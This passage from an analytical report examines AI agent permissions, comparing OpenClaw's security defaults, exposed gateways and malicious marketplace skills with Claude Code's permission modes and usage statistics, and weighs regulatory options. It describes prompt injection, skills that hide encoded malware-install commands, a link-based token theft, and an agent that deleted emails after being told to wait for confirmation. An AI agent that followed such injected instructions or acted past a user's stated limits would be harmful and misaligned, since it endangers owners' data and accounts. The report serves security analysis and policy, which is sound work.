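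OpenClaw's strictest published set-up, the "hardened baseline", keeps the gateway local, requires a token, and blocks the shell, file access and automation. The agent keeps its messaging tools but loses most of what makes it different from a chatbot. The project suggests starting with this set-up and restoring tools one at a time for agents the owner trusts.

Because settings can come from several places, OpenClaw has commands that display the effective result:

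- `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where commands will run and under what limits.
- `openclaw approvals get` compares the requested approval policy with the one stored on the host, and shows the outcome.
- `openclaw exec-policy show` lists the tool policies along with the local approval rules.
- `openclaw security audit` looks for risky settings, such as open group chats or a missing password.

Normally the stricter of the requested and host policies applies, but a session with full permissions can skip the host's check. According to the documentation, a tool listed in `exec-policy show` may not run, and an unlisted one may still be enabled, so the owner has to test it.

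### What it keeps on disk

Most of OpenClaw's credentials are in one hidden folder, `~/.openclaw`, or in its configuration and environment variables. They include:

- login data for the user's WhatsApp account;
- tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack bots;
- API keys and login tokens for the model provider;
- the gateway's own password or token;
- lists of people who may message the agent.

The folder also holds transcripts, which can contain private messages, file contents and any password that someone pasted into a chat. The project tells owners to restrict the folder to their own user account. This keeps out other users of the machine, but an unsandboxed agent normally runs under the owner's account, so its shell can still read the files. OpenClaw's sandbox blocks owners from mounting a list of credential and system folders inside it, and no setting turns this block off.

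For agents that control a browser, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) recommended a separate profile in January 2026 and advised against using the owner's everyday one.

### One trusted operator

The maintainers defend these defaults by saying that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, or for a team whose members trust each other. They argue that such a person can already run any command on the computer, so an agent that runs commands for them gives them no new power. They call the absence of prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They regard approvals as protection against accidents and tell anyone who needs a real barrier to use a sandbox or a separate machine.

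This is a good reply to one group of complaints. Some researchers reported that a colleague who can message a shared agent can use all its tools, or that two customers on one gateway can see each other's sessions. The maintainers agree that this happens, but they don't support sharing a gateway between people who don't trust each other. Those people need separate gateways and preferably separate computers. An owner who ignores this has misconfigured the product, much as if they had shared their password.

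Relying on a trusted owner is a weaker answer to prompt injection, because the owner can ask the agent to summarise an email from somebody they don't trust. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, reports CrowdStrike's warning that OpenClaw's broad tool access amplifies such attacks. It also reports Microsoft's advice to keep OpenClaw off primary work and personal accounts and run it in a dedicated virtual machine. The maintainers' January documentation acknowledged that injection can work even if only the owner can message the agent. Yet they usually close a report that relies on injection alone, unless the attack also gets past a login, policy or sandbox.

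This rule makes sense for sorting bug reports. No patch to OpenClaw can make a language model ignore every hostile instruction, and in the default configuration the injected command hasn't broken through any barrier, because there was none. But while the rule settles who is responsible for the risk, it doesn't reduce the risk to the owner.

The position also doesn't help when the agent makes a mistake without an attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported in early 2026 that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from her inbox after she had told it to wait for confirmation. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* quotes her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone". She had to run to the computer. Her instruction was only part of the conversation, and no software enforced it. A mail connection without the right to delete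 would have prevented the loss whatever the model did.

Some reports concerned flaws that are vulnerabilities even by the maintainers' definition. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes one from February. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent it the owner's token. If the owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker received the token and could use it to connect to the real gateway, loosen its settings and run commands. The attack worked even on a gateway closed to outside connections, because the owner's browser made the first contact.

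*ASTELD* concludes from the security companies' assessments that OpenClaw's problems are "structural, not incidental". That seems right for prompt injection, which arises because the agent reads text from strangers and can run shell commands. It is less convincing for flaws like the token leak, which a programmer can fix without changing what the agent is for.

### Malicious skills

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, in a campaign it named ClawHavoc. ClawSpiral puts the total number of skills on the marketplace at 2,857, which would make about 12% of them malicious. The count doesn't show how many people installed the malicious skills, and the share could have changed quickly because the marketplace was so new.

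The rate in Chen and colleagues' sample from SkillsMP was much lower, at about 0.5%, but they counted only malicious skills that leaked credentials.

Trend Micro found skills that presented malware as a component the user had to install first. Some hid the installation command in encoded text. The decoded command downloaded AMOS, a program that steals passwords from Macs. An agent that can run shell commands without asking for approval could follow such instructions itself.

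The maintainers tell owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. The advice is sound but hard to follow on a marketplace where strangers publish most of the code and many users can't read it. The project has since added a scan. From a beta version released at the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) blocks plugins and skill components by default if the scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish. Users can override the block with the flag `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`.

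### How many gateways were on the open internet

Anyone who can control the gateway has all the agent's access, so several security companies searched the internet for gateways that outsiders could reach.

| Study | Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | How it counted |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | The title of the control page |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | 679, rising to 31,674 | Distinct instances observed |
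| SecurityScorecard, first search | Before 9 February | 24,034 | The title of the control page |
| SecurityScorecard, report | 9 February | 40,214 | The page's icon |
| SecurityScorecard, later scan | February | Over 135,000 | Continuous scanning |
| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Several features of the server's replies |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) searched for the old names "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it could have missed installations that already used the new name. Cruz of Bitsight reports more than 30,000 instances over the whole period in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, so this higher figure may be a running total rather than the number online on one day.

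Techzine describes the rise in SecurityScorecard's count from 24,034 to 40,214 instances as growth during the investigation. Part of the rise probably came from the change of method, since searching by icon also finds pages with a different title. The instances in the report ran on 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The count of over 135,000 comes from *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a news article that appeared with the report. Censys found fewer than half as many seven weeks later. longform.social considers both figures sound and attributes the gap to differences in what the companies measured and when. Some owners may also have closed their gateways after the publicity. It is safe to say that tens of thousands of instances were exposed in February, but the evidence doesn't support a more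 exact number.

An exposed control page may still require a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances, about 32%, as vulnerable to remote code execution. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, presumably of a different total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that some control pages also exposed API keys for other services.

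### Whether the gateway accepted outside connections by default

SecurityScorecard blamed the default configuration. In Techzine's account, OpenClaw automatically listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network the computer was connected to, when it should have listened only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address that only the same computer can reach. Censys wrote that it listened locally by default. The project's own documentation supports Censys for ordinary installations:

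| Version | Where the gateway listened by default | Did it require a token or password? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.24-1 (25 January) | Loopback | Only if the owner set one; the setup wizard created a token |
| Latest documentation (autumn) | Loopback on an ordinary computer; all networks in a container | Yes; the gateway won't start on an outside address without one |

SecurityScorecard published its report two weeks after the January version, so the report's description was probably wrong for someone who installed OpenClaw on a laptop in the normal way. In January, the risk came from programs on the same computer. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) warned on 13 January that if an owner skipped the wizard, any such program could connect to the gateway and change its settings.

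A gateway could still end up open without its owner deliberately publishing it, mainly through containers. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that when OpenClaw detects a container, the gateway inside listens on all networks so that traffic can reach it, although whether outsiders can connect also depends on how the owner set up the container. OpenClaw was already doing this by May 2026, when it extended its container detection to another hosting service (OpenClaw, 2026). The January table entry doesn't show how gateways in containers behaved then, so SecurityScorecard may have been describing one of those.

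Hosting instructions can also expose a gateway. E2B rents out sandboxes, and a quick-start script in its *OpenClaw gateway* opened the gateway to the network and turned off the check on which device was connecting, though it still required a token. Of the instances SecurityScorecard found, 45% ran on Alibaba Cloud. People who rent a server usually want to reach it from somewhere else, so many of them probably opened the gateway themselves or followed a guide that did.

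### Other self-hosted agents

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a platform for running such agents, sandboxes them by default, unlike OpenClaw. Feig's *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data* recommends it for this sandbox and its narrow permissions. NemoClaw's default network access is similar to that of an ordinary OpenClaw installation. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls*, the gateway listens only on loopback by default, and an owner who wants remote access should expose the dashboard rather than the gateway. An OpenClaw user can get part of NemoClaw's protection by choosing OpenShell, the sandbox system it uses.

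Hermes, another self-hosted agent, also lets the owner separate the agent's work from its main program. According to OpenClaw, Hermes can run terminal commands, file operations and Python code in another environment while the main program handles tool requests. In both products, the agent's access then depends on the folders, network rules and credentials the owner gives that environment. This describes what an owner can set up in Hermes, not its default settings.

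*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested several related agents by attacking them. Against one of them, QClaw, 113 of 205 attacks (55%) succeeded, including 12 of 14 attempts to access credentials and 80% of attempts to send data out. The paper attributes these results to weak protection of credentials and a lack of control over outgoing data.

### How companies and governments responded

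Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the computers it manages, calling it "permission-hungry by nature". It doubted that companies could maintain such bans indefinitely if the agents prove as productive as their users claim. It recommended that people who want to experiment use a separate machine, a short list of permitted internet destinations and a gateway closed to outsiders. It also warned that an agent with full access to an inbox already meets all three of Willison's conditions for a data leak. Trend Micro advised security chiefs to treat an OpenClaw installation as strictly as they would a production server.

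Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to media reports that Infosecurity Magazine dates to early March. (The magazine gives the year as 2025, but the name OpenClaw did not exist then.) But a month before the warnings, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had run an OpenClaw training session attended by thousands of people.

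O'Reilly, the project's own security advisor, told the magazine that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business.

The maintainers also had the code examined. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's September announcement, reports that the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities under an OpenAI programme. Two were of high severity and none were critical, and the maintainers fixed all those that needed action. One lesson was that OpenClaw has to check permissions again during long jobs, so that a running task loses access when the owner withdraws it.

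## Default, maximum and actual permissions: which one to record

OpenClaw's default permissions are already close to its maximum. Claude Code's default permissions are much narrower than its maximum, and they have changed since the AI Agent Index recorded them, so there are several correct answers to the question of what Claude Code may do without asking permission.

### Four true descriptions of Claude Code

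Suppose Claude has written a short Python script and wants to run it.

| Description | Date | What happens to the script |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Agent Index entry | End of 2025 | The user gets a prompt |
| The default, auto mode | From 14 August 2026 on the Pro, Max and Team plans; from 28 September on the rest | The classifier allows or blocks it |
| The documented maximum, bypass permissions | 2026 | It runs |
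| Manual mode with a rule allowing every Python command, which many users had | June 2026 | It runs |

A developer in the last row could truthfully say they use Manual mode, in which the agent is meant to ask first. But for anything written in Python, their agent has nearly the same permissions as one in bypass mode.

The AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code lists permission for running shell commands, editing files and reading outside the starting folder. A separate field gives its autonomy level as L1 to L4. L1 is plan mode, which the annotator considered most like a simple chatbot, and L4 is an "auto approve mode" in which Claude takes several steps without approval. The entry therefore combines the default with part of a wider profile, and it omits bypass mode.

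By "auto approve mode", the annotator probably meant an older setting that skipped some or all of the prompts. The entry can't refer to auto mode, which Anthropic released three months after the index's cutoff, though someone reading it in late 2026 could easily confuse the two.

The L1 end of the range also depends on how the user started the session. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks in a terminal session where bypass mode, the widest mode, is available, even if it isn't in use. Claude still has instructions to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes ahead without a prompt.

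### What users run

Anthropic published four figures on how people use Claude Code's permissions when it announced the new default in August 2026:

| Figure | Out of |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| 49.5% had written a rule by hand that allows shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
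| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |

The last two figures can't be added to conclude that 87% of use is unsupervised, because one is a share of people and the other a share of sessions. If ten developers start 100 sessions in a week, 25 of them in bypass mode, the share of sessions is 25%, but the share of developers who used bypass mode could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It is 10% if one developer started all 25 of those sessions, and 100% if each developer started ten sessions and used bypass mode for two or three.

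The two shares of users can't be added either, because the same person can be in both. They sum to 111.5%, so if both cover the same population, at least 11.5% of users had done both, and the share who had done at least one could be from 62% to 100%. The 62% figure also has no time limit, so a person who clicked "don't ask again" once counts the same as one who uses bypass mode every day.

The rules that users write are often very broad. After the 49.5%, Anthropic adds that "5% allow any shell command outright" and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. These are the most informative figures Anthropic has released on the subject, but it isn't clear what they are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had given Claude Code something close to full shell access, which is nearly all of the 49.5% who had written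 a rule. If they are shares of the rule-writers, the figure is about 24% of active users. The lower figure is a little easier to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that a sizable minority of its internal Codex traffic came from users who allowed every `python` command, but that finding covers a different product and different users.

The 97% approval rate leaves out people who no longer see prompts. A session in bypass mode produces almost none, and a broad rule removes many more. An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the approval rate at 93%. If Anthropic measured both rates the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, which could mean that people became less careful or that Claude proposed fewer bad commands.

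All these figures predate the new default. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week in June, and then auto mode began setting the broadest rules aside. The bypass figure doesn't show where those sessions ran. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, and a session there is much less worrying than one on a laptop with the company's cloud keys. The figures probably also miss some users, because telemetry can be turned off.

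### The index's rule for agent-building platforms

Each customer builds their own agents on a platform such as HubSpot's Breeze, so there is no single agent to describe. Staufer and colleagues told annotators to record the most capable agent that a user could readily configure and to note the default options. If a company offered both ready-made agents and an agent builder for similar purposes, the two shared one entry, which described the most capable agent from either.

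This rule only partly works for Breeze. A customer creating a Breeze agent decides whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. But an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues rated Breeze agents L1 to L3 during design and L5 when deployed with automatic triggers.

For a small firm that fills in a template and leaves approval on, L5 is too high. The rule also makes a flexible platform look riskier than a rigid one, even if most customers of both choose cautious settings. It makes comparisons between entries unreliable too. Claude Code is a finished product, and its approval field describes the default. Turning on bypass mode takes one flag at launch, which surely counts as "readily configured", but the platform rule didn't apply to Claude Code.

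Recording only defaults would be worse for Breeze, because the entry would be "approval required" and would omit the unattended workflows that are a main reason for buying such a platform. It would also miss the event-triggered agents deployed on OpenAI's Agent Builder, n8n and the other platforms of this kind. The whole group of agents that nobody is likely to be watching would then appear to be assistants that ask for approval before acting.

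An agent with the highest autonomy rating can have fairly narrow access, so recording the most capable agent doesn't establish how much harm it could do. Breeze agents, for example, act mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural limit on their outside effects.

### How a correct entry becomes wrong

Defaults can differ between customers of the same product, as they did in August and September 2026 while Anthropic moved Claude Code to auto mode one group of customers at a time. Even a Pro subscriber could still get Manual. According to Anthropic's documentation of 23 September, Claude Code started in Manual if it couldn't fetch its "feature flags", which Anthropic's servers send to switch features on. This could happen in the first session after an installation, so a researcher who installed Claude Code on a clean machine and checked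 the default only once might have recorded the wrong one.

By November the starting mode depended on the user's model instead of their plan. Users who chose an older model such as Opus 4.5 still started in Manual, as did everyone whenever Anthropic had temporarily turned auto mode off.

The default also depends on the app and the folder. A project's settings file can make terminal sessions in that folder start in plan mode, but the VS Code extension ignores this setting. The same file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, presumably because a downloaded project could otherwise loosen the agent's limits. Codex recommends a different sandbox depending on whether the folder is under version control.

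Administrators can change the default and the maximum separately. If a company makes Manual the default mode, employees can still switch to auto unless the company disables auto mode. It has to disable bypass mode separately. An administrator can also set a default that allows more than the public one. Anthropic reports that the health company Garner Health had already made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees by the time of the August announcement.

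Permissions can also change within days. Claude Code's changelog has entries for seven dates between 30 October and 10 November 2026, and six of them include a change to permissions or the rules around them. On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell action sent their account email address to the network. On 9 November, it narrowed the check to a particular kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking, so a description of the check written on 5 November would have been out of date four days later.

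Web pages don't always show that they have changed. The announcement dated 7 August names an Ultra plan in its title, but the documentation of 23 September lists only Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic most likely added Ultra to the announcement later, though the only update marked on it concerns something else. Documentation can also fall behind the software. OpenAI's page still listed Codex's `untrusted` policy as an option after Codex had stopped accepting it.

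In Claude Code's settings, the value `default` means Manual mode, which is no longer the default. The name dates from when it was, and existing programs rely on it. A user who has written `"defaultMode": "default"` since the change has deliberately chosen Manual over the current default. A researcher who searched settings files for that value would count some of the most cautious users as people who had never changed anything. Claude Code now also accepts the clearer value `manual`, but older files still contain `default`.

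### A record for one configuration

Most of these errors come from leaving out a condition, so the conditions come first in the record below. It is based on Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026.

| Field | Claude Code |
|---|---|
| **Date** | 24 November 2026 |
| **Version** | 2.1.311 or later |
| **Plan and app** | Interactive terminal session on any plan, with a supported model, no earlier settings and no HIPAA configuration |
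| **Default** | Auto mode: reads and most edits in the working folder go ahead, and a classifier reviews most other actions. The sandbox is off |
| **Maximum** | Bypass permissions, with the extra variable that removes the prompt before deleting critical folders |
| **Who can raise it** | The user, by a flag at launch or in their own settings. A project's files cannot, and nobody can enter bypass mode from a session that started without it |
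| **Who can cap it** | An administrator, who can disable auto mode, bypass mode or both |
| **What stays blocked at the default** | Sending private data outside, unless the user leaves auto mode. Deleting a critical folder needs a person's approval, and Claude Code refuses if nobody answers within two minutes |
| **What stays blocked at the maximum** | Whatever the user's deny rules cover. Ask rules still produce a prompt, as do connectors that the organisation has set to require approval |
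| **Share in use** | 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic on 7 August 2026, before the default changed. No share given for auto mode |

The maximum is conditional because the variable has no effect if the user has any deny or ask rule covering shell commands, edits or reads. Users therefore cannot combine the widest setting with a prompt before `git push`. The share in use needs its own date and source because it will nearly always be older than the rest of the record.

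Claude Code needs several records because its permissions depend on how it is run. Scripted runs still start in Manual, while cloud sessions ignore a bypass setting in a settings file. A product with connectors or payments would also need separate default and maximum entries for each kind of access. One product could need ten or twenty records, but a developer could generate most of them automatically. OpenClaw already has a command that prints the sandbox settings in force. Its security audit also gives each risky setting a fixed identifier, which OpenClaw says lets a company set an alarm for it.

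The version number is the most important detail for keeping a record useful. It ties the entry to one release, so the entry stays true of that release even after a later one changes the permissions, and readers can compare the two.

### Which profile should a rule address?

A regulator who wanted to limit what agents may do would have to choose one of the three profiles, or some mixture.

The default is the easiest to regulate because the developer chooses it and an inspector can check it on a new account. Many people never change it. Only about 17% of users turned on the read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, for example. But a strict default can drive people to the loosest setting. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. If a law had required approval for every command, the developer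 would have complied, and a quarter of sessions might still have started with almost no checks.

A rule based on the maximum would cover those sessions. It would also be harder to get around by pairing a cautious default with a switch that turns it off. But the maximum distinguishes poorly between products, because almost any agent with an unrestricted shell can do whatever the user's account can do. It also treats bypass mode in a disposable container, where it is a reasonable choice, the same as bypass mode on a family computer. And a cap means little for open-source software such as OpenClaw, because an owner can edit the program to remove it.

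Actual use is closest to what causes harm, but usually only the developer has data on it, and sometimes nobody does. OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, and the maker of an agent-building platform may see little of what its customers deploy. A rule on use would also hold developers responsible for other people's choices, and it could apply only after those choices were made. Collecting enough data to enforce it would mean monitoring developers' work more closely than many companies would accept.

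It is probably best to regulate the default in general, and the maximum only for a short list of actions that are very hard to undo, such as deleting a live database together with its backups. Developers would have to report usage data, with clear denominators, but would not have to keep usage below a limit. Those reports would show whether a stricter default was protecting people or leading them to switch to bypass mode. A reference work should record the default and the maximum for every product, since both are public, and treat neither as evidence of what people do.

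### What existing standards ask for

Documentation standards for AI mostly describe models, data or companies. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats, including model cards and system cards, which report how a developer tested a model or system. They knew of no comparable format for agents apart from the agent cards in the two editions of the index. They conclude that voluntary reporting falls short and that structured requirements may be needed.

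A model's documentation can't establish an agent's permission profile, because the same model can run in Manual mode on one computer and bypass mode on another. The index's paper lists Claude Code among four agents with their own system cards, but Claude Code's entry in the index cites the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The entry also lists certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, which concern how a company manages security and AI. A company could hold both regardless of which mode its product starts in.

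The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has requirements that roughly parallel default, maximum and actual permissions. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must collect data on how the system performs once it is on the market. A default is good evidence of intended use, and a documented bypass flag makes at least some misuse foreseeable. But the Act defines most high-risk systems by purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, so these requirements would usually not cover a coding agent on a developer's laptop, however broad its permissions.
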